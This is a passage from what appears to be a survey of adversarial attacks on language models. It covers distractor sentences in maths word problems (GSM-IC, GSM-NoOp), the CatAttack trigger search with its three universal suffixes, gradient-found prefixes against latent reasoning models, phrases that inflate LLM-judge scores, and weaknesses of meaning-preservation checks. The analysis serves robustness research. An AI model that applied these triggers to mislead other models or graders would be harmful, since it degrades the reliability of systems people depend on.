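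Answering some questions takes more than one sentence of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph names the doctrine of uniformitarianism, and its next sentence explains what "this theory" states. A filter that keeps only the explanation removes the name, which is the answer.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues tested models that learn to select relevant text and answer using only that selection. The table compares one of these models with a BERT model that reads the full input. Each cell gives the score in percent before and after adding a distractor, averaged over positions at the start and the end.

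| Task | Reads everything | Selects text first |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

Selection helped with fact-checking and beer reviews. On SQuAD, it lowered the score on clean inputs by 10 points and did not improve the score under attack. It made the hotel results worse because the selector picked words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the selector picked that adjective 98.5% of the time.

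Chen and colleagues then inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. On fact-checking, the score under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, while the score without an attack fell by only 0.2 points. Although the random sentences did not resemble the attacks, training on them led the selector to leave out more of the misleading sentences.

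### When the original label is no longer correct

A random Wikipedia sentence is rarely relevant to the claim being checked, so the original label is almost always still correct. Triggers and distractors are riskier to train on because they can change the correct label. If the training data keeps the old label when that happens, the model learns to ignore words that matter.

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors". Arockiaraj and colleagues found that one trigger for NLI, the word "no", lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.2%. Adding it to this hypothesis gives "No animals are outdoors", which contradicts the premise.

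Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 and "entailment" 0.02. If the training data has the correct new label, "contradiction", the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and training hardly changes the model. If the data keeps the old label, "entailment", the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and training pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer.

Ordinary training data also contains genuine contradictions that begin with "no". Suppose there are 200 of these and 800 altered pairs that still have the label "entailment", and that only their labels distinguish the two groups. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "entailment" a probability of 800/1,000, or 0.8. After such training, the model would tend to label "No dogs are running" as entailed by the premise about the two dogs. Its score on the trigger test would still rise, because that test also counts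 "entailment" as correct.

Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained only their sentiment model, so they did not measure this effect in NLI. But their search could also add strong praise to a negative review, which the training data still labeled "negative". Part of the gain under attack may therefore come from training the model to ignore real opinions.

Reading comprehension has the same problem when a distractor answers the question. No one checked the sentences that Jia and Liang used for training. Wang and Bansal found that some of the errors their retrained model still made came from distractors that answered the question.

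Marcus rejected distractors that contained the correct answer, but this does not exclude sentences that give a different answer. One question is what committees in the Scottish Parliament are compared to other systems, and the expected answer is "stronger". In the distractor, they are "like elephants in the African savannah compared to other systems", which is absurd but does answer the question. Of 100 sampled errors by the model trained without distractors, 29 involved distractors that kept some of the question's nouns, though these may not all have answered the question.

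Having people relabel every altered example would solve the problem, but it would be expensive. In NLI, a cheaper option is to add text only to the premises of entailment and contradiction pairs, where adding a statement consistent with the premise rarely changes the label.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh instead trained ELECTRA-base both on changes that keep the answer the same and on changes that alter it. In some examples, they added "Some claim they didn't win" after "The Broncos won" and kept the answer "Broncos". In others, they changed the original sentence to "The Broncos didn't win" and made "no answer" the correct output, so a model that ignores every negation would get these wrong. This training raised exact match on AddSent only from 88.43% to 88.93%, but AddSent contains only additions that are supposed to leave the answer unchanged. They report no separate test of whether the model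 got better at noticing when a negation changes the answer.

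## Do irrelevant additions still mislead large language models?

Much of the later research on irrelevant text uses mathematics word problems. Each problem has one numerical answer that anyone can check. An added sentence can change this answer only if it changes a quantity in the calculation or what the question asks for. It should therefore be easier than with film reviews to tell whether an addition changes the correct answer, but people still disagree about some of the best-known examples.

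### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic. They took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica is still 24. (The sentence also implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, which might distract a human reader too.)

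The researchers wrote templates that varied whether the added sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character, such as "Jeanne's neighbor", and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. This gave them 58,052 altered problems, called GSM-IC. They checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution.

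The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on a sample of 4,000 altered problems. For the last column, the prompt also included the instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information".

| Prompting method | Original problems (%) | Irrelevant sentence added (%) | Sentence and instruction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example solved step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| One example split into subproblems | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
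| One example solved with a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| No example, only "Let's think step by step" | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. If a model solves a problem partly by luck, almost any edit to the problem can change its answer. But luck doesn't explain why accuracy depended on what the added sentence was about. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off topic, for example about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic.

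In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that Maria's neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months, which gives no reason to change the answer. With the subproblem method, the model decided that Maria buys soap every 10 months and answered $960.

With step-by-step prompting, telling the model to ignore irrelevant information recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised accuracy more, to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all the altered problems, but not reliably.

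It is unclear why the instruction helped. It may have led the model to check each fact more carefully. But it also gave the model new information. School problems usually contain only relevant facts, so a solver has some reason to try to use every number, and the instruction removes that reason.

### Do five small kiwis count?

The same uncertainty affects a better-known test. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also introduced GSM-NoOp, a set in which each problem has an extra clause that seems relevant but calls for no operation. In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted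 the five smaller ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a harder set by adding two clauses that do affect the calculation, such as a discount on large bills. The table compares these additions with the irrelevant ones.

| Model | No addition (%) | Two relevant clauses (%) | An irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
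| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy more than the relevant clauses in every row, although the relevant clauses made the problems longer and added steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. A model trained on many problems in which the solver subtracts damaged or unwanted fruit may subtract the small kiwis too.

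Statisticians have criticised other parts of this research. *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) found that changing the names and numbers in the original problems made no statistically significant difference to accuracy for 21 of the 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 open models and found significant changes in only eight. Neither result explains the effect of the irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 32 points, far more than chance variation on 100 templates would produce.

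A more serious objection is that the clauses may not be irrelevant. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post, applies Grice's idea that listeners expect remarks to be relevant. If a friend asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five are small, the listener may suppose that small ones don't count. The word "but" strengthens this impression, because it often introduces an exception. In a conversation described in the post, ChatGPT answered 190 after being told that test questions can include irrelevant details meant to mislead. This was a single conversation, the same question wasn't tried without the explanation for comparison, and the explanation nearly gave away the solution.

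The objection is stronger for some of the published examples than for others:

- Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. The question explicitly asks about now, so this is a plain mistake.
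- Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3. The question is how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating a loaf doesn't change what it cost, but the word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, and some readers might make the same adjustment.

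The kiwi example falls somewhere between these two. Small kiwis count too, so 190 is the best answer, but a reader who answered 185 would still have understood the arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found some evidence against the Gricean explanation. In one test, the prompt contained eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. A person would probably conclude that the extra clauses can be ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But both are small models, so a stronger model such as GPT-4o might have learned more from the examples.

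### Removing the ambiguous clauses

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by removing ambiguous clauses. Apple had not released the original GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 judged 117 of those irrelevant and the rest ambiguous or relevant.

Accuracy dropped about as much with all 945 clauses as in the original test. With the 117 clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points. A set of 117 problems is too small to rule out a loss of a few points, but a 30-point loss would be easy to detect.

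The filter removed some bad test items. One rejected clause says that officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the player's score. A model that adjusts the total has read the problem correctly, but a test that keeps the old total as the answer would count the adjustment as an error.

But the filter may also have removed fair but difficult items. Another rejected clause says that some goods cost €12 each last month. If the question is about today's price, a careful reader should ignore this, as with Liam's school supplies. The filter, GPT-5.5, is also a language model, so it may share the tested models' difficulty in recognising irrelevant information. If the same clauses confuse it, it will call them ambiguous and remove the problems that the tested models get wrong. The drop would then be small partly because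 the models share this weakness.

Opus also labelled the clauses, but it agreed with GPT-5.5 only moderately (0.32 out of 1, corrected for chance). One auditor kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, so the result does not depend on using the stricter auditor. Human labels would make it more convincing. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* shows that irrelevant numbers alone no longer do much harm to these models' performance, and even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, handled the 117 clauses well. The paper doesn't show that every clause the filter removed would have misled a person.

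Another way to avoid the dispute is to generate problems whose structure is known. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built problems from graphs that record how the quantities depend on each other, and added distractors to the graphs. The graph then determines whether a quantity matters, so no one has to judge why a speaker would mention it. The distractors still led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic errors. Training on strong distractors helped, including on problems unlike those in the training data.

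### Searching for text that works on any problem

The clause about small kiwis fits only problems about fruit. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) introduced CatAttack, a method for finding sentences that could be added to any mathematics problem. These sentences are much like the universal triggers of 2019, but the search for them doesn't use gradients. The main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Because R1 writes long solutions and is slow to query, the researchers searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested the results on R1.

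The search works on one problem at a time. GPT-4o receives the problem and its correct answer, and adds words before or after the problem. It then criticises its own version and revises it if the original problem has changed. V3 answers the altered problem, and another model compares this answer with the correct one. If V3 is right, GPT-4o receives the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

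Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 problems and discarded the 382 that V3 got wrong without any addition. For 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%, the search found an addition that made V3 fail. R1 also failed on 114 of these 574, or about 20%.

The researchers then checked the 114 failures by hand. Only about 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, although GPT-4o was told to preserve it. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the researchers' own solution. That leaves about 55 real errors (114 × 0.6 × 0.8), roughly half the apparent number. R1 might have got a few of these wrong even without the added text.

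Changed answers were much rarer in Jia and Liang's test, where crowdworkers screened the distractors. CatAttack relied on GPT-4o to check its own work.

From the successful attacks, the researchers chose three sentences that did not depend on the problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

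(The paper describes these as suffixes that "consistently altered the correct answer", but presumably means the model's answer.)

### What a threefold increase means

Rajeev and colleagues added each sentence to 225 new problems and ran the models six times on every version. Without an added sentence, R1 was wrong 1.5% of the time. The paper reports the effect of each added sentence as a multiple of this rate. The table shows these multiples as percentages. This conversion assumes that the paper lists the multiples in the same order as it introduces the sentences. The second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

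| Added text | Errors by R1 (%) | Errors by the smaller model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Advice about saving | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Fact about cats | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Question about 175 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Error with at least one of the three | 4.5 | 8.0 |

The paper's claim that the triggers make errors three times as likely comes from the last row. This row counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so chance errors add up, as they did for people in the AddSent test. If the sentences had no effect and R1 made independent errors 1.5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in three attempts would be

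1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%,

which is almost exactly the 4.5% in the table. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.3%, slightly more than the 8.0% observed.

This doesn't prove that the triggers were useless. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the formula probably predicts too many failures. The right comparison would be three attempts at each unaltered problem.

The results for single sentences don't have this problem. On 225 problems, the question that mentions 175 raised R1's errors from about three to about seven, and the advice about saving raised them to about six. The fact about cats had no measurable effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by less than one percentage point, although the paper's abstract says that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. All of these differences amount to only a few problems, and the paper gives no margins of error.

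### A fact about cats and a hint

The three sentences also differ in how they could affect a careful reader. One problem asks for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips, given that the first two are heads. The correct answer is 7/128, but V3 answered 7/32 with the fact about cats added. How long cats sleep has no bearing on coin flips, so nobody could defend V3's answer by arguing that the writer might have meant something different.

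The advice about saving is clearly irrelevant to a problem about the function 2x² − ln x, but less clearly so to a problem about money. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes 10 months to earn back the initial cost. Her monthly revenue must be $25,000/10 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice to save at least 20% of earnings added, V3 answered $4,625. Kim would need this revenue if she saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to pay back $2,500 a month, since 2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625. The problem doesn't say that Kim follows the advice, so $4,000 is still the better answer, but the model seems to have treated the advice as a condition, and a person might do the same.

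"Could the answer possibly be around 175?" is different again, because it gives the reader evidence about the answer. People who ask such a question usually have a reason to think that the answer is near that number. The original problem still determines the correct answer, but the text now contains a hint about it. Rajeev and colleagues encouraged such hints in their instructions to GPT-4o, which include the example "If 5x + 2 = 17, then what is x? The answer is 4, right?" and the comment that the mathematics stays the same. The solution to the equation is still 3, but a student might reasonably wonder whether the teacher had misprinted the question.

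One of R1's solutions shows how the hint affected it. The problem asks for the length of one side of a triangle, and without the hint R1 correctly answered 61. With the hint, it used the wrong equation, found no length that fitted all the conditions, wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175", and gave 175 as its final answer. Someone who is stuck might sensibly rely on a hint, so the error was partly a reasonable response to misleading evidence, but R1 was stuck only because it had made a mistake in the geometry.

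Another example may not show an error. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. If B is Bob's weight and J is Jim's, then B − 3J = B/4, so J = B/4 and B = 160. According to the paper, V3's answer changed from 171.43 to 160 when the hint was added, which would be a change from wrong to right. The two numbers may be in the wrong order, since 171.43 is closer to 175.

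The fact about cats is therefore the fairest test of whether irrelevant text misleads a model, and it was the least effective of the three additions on R1. The hint worked best, but it also gives a reader the most reason to reconsider.

### Numbers in front of a problem

R1 and similar models write their reasoning as text. *Latent* reasoning models instead compute the intermediate steps as a short series of vectors, which is faster but leaves no readable solution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether added text affects latent reasoning models more than models that reason in text.

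They searched for a prefix of three or five tokens for each problem. If s is the prefix and x is the problem, the search tries to maximise

p(chosen wrong answer | s, x) − p(correct answer | s, x).

The researchers used gradients to find candidate replacement tokens, as with the 2019 triggers, but each prefix only has to work on one problem. They also tried 30 ready-made sentences, most of them plain facts with a number, such as "A week has 7 days." The table shows the results on GSM8K. The last column is the average share of previously correct answers that stayed correct when one of the 30 sentences was added.

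| Model | Form of reasoning | No prefix (%) | Three tokens (%) | Five tokens (%) | Answers kept with a number fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Text | 77.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Text | 40.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 72.6 |
| CODI | Vectors | 56.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 63.9 |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors | 42.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 40.4 |
| RoT | Vectors | 24.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 46.9 |

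CODI is built on Llama-3.2-1B, so the difference between these two probably comes more from the form of reasoning than from the underlying model. Numbers seem to be a large part of the problem. About 70% of the five-token prefixes found for CODI contained a number, compared with about 1% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues banned numbers from the search, CODI's accuracy fell to 26.0%, compared with 7.8% when numbers were allowed.

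The number facts are good test material because most of them, like tautologies, tell the reader nothing new. Some could matter, though, such as "Today is the 3rd of the month" in a problem about dates. The latent models did worse with these facts than with random tokens, while the facts and random tokens had similar effects on the two models that reason in text. All of these models have at most about two billion parameters, so the results may not apply to large commercial models.

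### What is a model's judgement worth?

A prefix found by searching over tokens could accidentally change the problem. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to judge whether each prefix could change the correct answer. It flagged at most 2.04% of the three-token prefixes (one of 49) for any combination of model and dataset, and none of the five-token prefixes.

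This is weaker evidence than the same result from human readers, and the researchers report no human check. Qwen3.5-4B is a fairly small model, and the other tests found errors on tasks like deciding whether a number matters to a problem. Even the two auditors in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which were much stronger models, often disagreed.

The text that a model judges can also influence its verdict. Raina, Liusie and Gales had already found phrases that raise the scores models give to summaries and dialogue replies. A change in meaning can hardly explain these results. An extra phrase might deserve a lower score because it reads badly, but four words that suit any reply should hardly ever turn a mediocre answer into an excellent one. A large rise is therefore the grader's mistake, even if readers disagree about the exact score. The prefixes in the latent reasoning test did not target Qwen3.5-4B,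 so there is no particular reason to think that they fooled it, but they may still have influenced its verdict.

The judge would have to be wrong very often to change the conclusion here. It flagged one of the 168 three-token prefixes for CODI on GSM8K, or 0.6%, as changing the problem's meaning. Even if it had missed nine out of every ten such prefixes, the true share would be about 6%, whereas CODI lost 86% of its correct answers. Three tokens also leave little room to state a new condition. The judge is therefore reliable enough to support the claim that most of these failures are real, but it would not be for CatAttack's first set of altered problems, where people found that about 40% had changed their meaning.

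### Does longer reasoning help?

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether reasoning models resist added text better when they reason for longer. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini addition, multiplication and harder mathematics problems. In the prompt, they told the model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

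This design avoids the dispute about the kiwis because the prompt explicitly marks which text doesn't count. The correct answer stays the same whatever the attacker writes between the markers.

One attack added many examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In another, a language model wrote the added text and revised it after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. The success rate generally fell as the target models spent more computation on reasoning, in many cases towards zero. In some tests it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's request. The researchers did not train the target models against these attacks.

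The result applies most directly to text that a model has been told to ignore. Ordinary irrelevant sentences aren't labeled that way, so the model has to work out that they don't matter. The attacks also had specific targets, so a lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

The no-operation test gives mixed evidence that reasoning helps models ignore irrelevant additions. On questions with an irrelevant clause added, o1-preview scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1-mini scored only three points higher. These models differ in more than how long they reason, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

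A longer solution can also be a sign that the added text confused the model. On the triangle problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens to reach the correct answer without the hint and 16,420 to reach the wrong one with it. Across the CatAttack tests, 16.2% of R1's responses and 9.9% of o1's were more than twice as long for the altered problem as for the original. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a second attempt at an unaltered problem is more than twice as long as the first, so some of the increase may be ordinary variation. When the added sentence does cause the increase, the user pays for the extra computation even if the answer is correct.

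## How do tests of meaning preservation treat added text?

Researchers began asking language models whether an addition changes a problem fairly recently. Earlier researchers scored how similar the altered text was to the original, or asked people. Two papers built general frameworks around such checks but tested them mainly on attacks that replace words.

### Damage to the input and damage to the output

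In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue that an attack on machine translation should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. Without the first requirement, an attacker could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and count the new translation as a mistake.

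Their framework needs two similarity scores between 0 and 1. The first, s_src, compares the original source sentence with the altered one. The second, s_tgt, compares the model's translation with a correct reference translation. If s_tgt is b before the attack and a after it, the relative loss is

d_tgt = (b − a) / b,

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The success of the attack is

S = s_src + d_tgt.

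S is above 1 when d_tgt is greater than 1 − s_src, meaning the translation lost more than the source did. Suppose the source similarity is 0.8 and the translation score falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The relative loss is 0.3, so S is 1.1 and the attack succeeds. If the source similarity were 0.6, the same loss would give an S of 0.9 and the attack would fail.

Michel and colleagues compared three ways of changing up to three words per sentence. On one French-to-English model, swapping letters inside words scored about 1.10, replacing words with any other words scored just under 1.00, and replacing them with words that have similar embeddings scored 0.93. Only the letter swaps consistently averaged above 1.

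For classification, Michel and colleagues suggest setting s_tgt to 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and adjusting the threshold. The threshold must be adjusted because an attack that turns a correct answer into a wrong one always has a relative loss of 1, so S exceeds 1 whenever the two inputs are at all similar. They don't give a new threshold, so the result for triggers and distractors depends on how much similarity the tester requires.

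They prefer human ratings of similarity where possible, on a scale with six levels:

- 0: the two sentences have nothing in common, or one of them makes no sense;
- 1: they share a topic but make different claims about it;
- 2: they disagree on something important;
- 3: they agree on everything important but not on the details;
- 4: they convey the same thing, but some of the wording sounds odd;
- 5: they convey the same thing, and both read as correct sentences.

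A tautology such as "and true is true" would probably get a 4. The Jeff Dean sentence is harder to rate, because the longer passage keeps every detail of the original and adds one. The scale is also symmetric, so adding a sentence to a passage gets the same rating as deleting it, although a deletion can remove the only answer to a question.

### Why "nobody" scores higher than a tautology

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. They compared three machine translation metrics with human ratings of 900 French sentence pairs. The correlation was 0.586 for chrF, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. chrF also had the highest correlation on English pairs, at 0.497.

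chrF measures how many short character sequences two texts share. Precision P is the share of the new text's sequences that match the original, and recall R is the share of the original's sequences that survive. The version used here gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R).

The sentence "A man is playing guitar" has 19 letters without spaces. If an attacker adds text before or after it, every character sequence in the original remains, so R is 1. Adding "nobody" brings the total to 25 letters, of which 19 match the original. For single characters alone, P is 19/25 = 0.76 and chrF is 3.8/4.04, or about 0.94.

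The full measure uses sequences of one to six characters and averages P and R over the six lengths. For "nobody", the six precisions are 19/25, 18/24, and so on down to 14/20. The table compares this addition with a tautology.

| Added text | Letters added | chrF, single characters | Average precision, full measure | chrF, full measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 6 | 0.94 | 0.732 | 0.93 |
| and true is true | 13 | 0.88 | 0.558 | 0.86 |

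The full measure lowers both scores slightly, but the word that may reverse the sentence's meaning still scores higher than the phrase that leaves it logically unchanged.

When the original text stays in one piece, chrF depends only on the lengths of the original and the addition. A shorter addition therefore scores higher than a longer one, even if it is more harmful. "Indeed" would get the same score as "nobody" because both have six letters.

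Longer inputs make the problem worse. Suppose a passage about a bakery has 600 characters, not counting spaces. Adding "Correction: it opens at eight" changes the opening time but gives a chrF of about 0.99, while adding the Jeff Dean sentence leaves the opening time the same and gives 0.98.

Both scores in the table are also high by the standards of the French test, where 90% of the pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. But chrF depends on which text is treated as the original. If the two texts are swapped, "nobody" scores 0.77 and the tautology scores 0.61. Both scores are then below 0.78, and their order is still wrong.

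This doesn't contradict the correlations Michel and colleagues found, because their pairs differed in replaced words or swapped letters. A replacement removes part of the original, so recall falls as the attacker replaces more. When text is only added, recall stays at 1 whether or not the meaning changes. Michel and colleagues nevertheless list Jia and Liang's method among attacks "centered around" preserving meaning, although Jia and Liang chose additions that change the meaning.

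### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues use separate requirements instead of a single score. In their framework, an altered input is a successful adversarial example if it fools the model and satisfies every constraint that applies. The constraints fall into four categories:

- semantics, which requires the altered text to keep the original meaning;
- grammaticality, which rules out new grammatical errors;
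- overlap, which limits how many characters may change;
- non-suspicion, which requires the text to look unaltered.

The attacker's situation determines which requirements an attack must meet. To test whether changes to a text preserve its meaning, Morris and colleagues ask people to rate their agreement that they do, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), and require an average of at least 4. They advise against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words.

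They tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. Both averaged below 4, with TextFooler at 3.28 and GeneticAttack at 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints. They used human ratings to choose a minimum embedding similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and rejected changes that introduced errors the grammar checker could detect. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, but the attack success rate on five datasets fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, from 85–95% to 5–15%.

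The same drop should not be expected for added text. On film reviews, the stricter attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. Its success rate rose to 52.9% without the limit on swapped words, 28.7% without the limit on whole texts, and 11.6% without the grammar check. The limit on swapped words therefore reduced the attack's success the most, and it has no equivalent for added text because there is no old word to compare with the new one.

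The paper's overview of attacks has no row for added sentences or universal triggers. The closest row, "Word Insertion or Removal", covers attacks that add or delete important words and are meant to satisfy all four constraints, whereas AddSent is not meant to satisfy the first.

The question put to human raters is also ambiguous when text is added. One rater could agree that adding the Jeff Dean sentence to the Super Bowl passage preserves the original meaning, because everything in the original is still there, while another could disagree because the passage now makes a new claim. When a word is replaced, these two readings of the question rarely lead to different answers.

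### Do sentence encoders do better?

A sentence encoder turns a text into a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Encoders do well on ordinary sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and 0.865 for a version of BERT.

Adversarial texts are harder to judge because they usually share most of their words with the original. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took news articles that TextFooler had attacked and replaced the words it had changed with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the antonym versions almost the same similarity scores as the synonym versions. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed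 above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

The check on individual words worked much better against antonyms. It uses embeddings that researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and it separated antonyms from true synonyms almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance). But it compares an old word with its replacement, so it can't be applied to added text.

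Encoder scores for added text also depend heavily on where the text is added. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, into documents. The table shows the average similarity between the original and altered documents when the insertion was a fifth as long as the original. The encoders differ in how they represent word order.

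| How the encoder represents position | Added at the start | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed vector for each position | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotation of the word vectors | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty for distance between words | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The placeholder text adds equally little meaning in either position, so meaning can't explain the difference. A trigger placed before a review would be more likely to fail a fixed threshold than the same words placed after it. For two of the three types, a threshold of 0.95 would reject the addition at the start but accept it at the end.

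Lee and colleagues found the same bias toward early sentences after shuffling them, so it does not seem to arise just because writers often put the main point first. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the embedding of the full text had a similarity of 0.87 with that of the beginning and 0.73 with that of the end.

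Newer encoders still have trouble with negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embeddings failed even a simple example. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check flagged none of the 56 edits that changed the meaning. One edit turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two full instructions had a similarity of 0.96.

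Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, whereas restating it faithfully can change nearly every word. A score that mostly reflects shared wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original. "Nobody" and "and true is true" differ in the same way, but less so.

Encoders still appear to contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two encoders ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, though the test had only ten pairs of each type per task. But no single threshold worked well, because the best threshold changed with the amount of shared wording. Added text would raise the same problem, since one extra word would need a different threshold from an extra sentence.

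### Entailment as a test of meaning

In principle, natural language inference is better suited to judging added text than a similarity score, because entailment has a direction. Two texts have the same literal meaning if each entails the other. A passage with an added distractor entails the original passage, but the original does not entail the longer one. Adding a tautology preserves entailment in both directions, while adding the word "nobody" in a way that turns a sentence into a denial breaks it in both.

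A natural language inference (NLI) model could distinguish added text that preserves the original information from added text that cancels it, but it couldn't determine whether the correct output had changed. For example, adding "She won another in June" to a passage about Lena's win in May cancels nothing, but it changes the correct answer to "When did Lena last win?"

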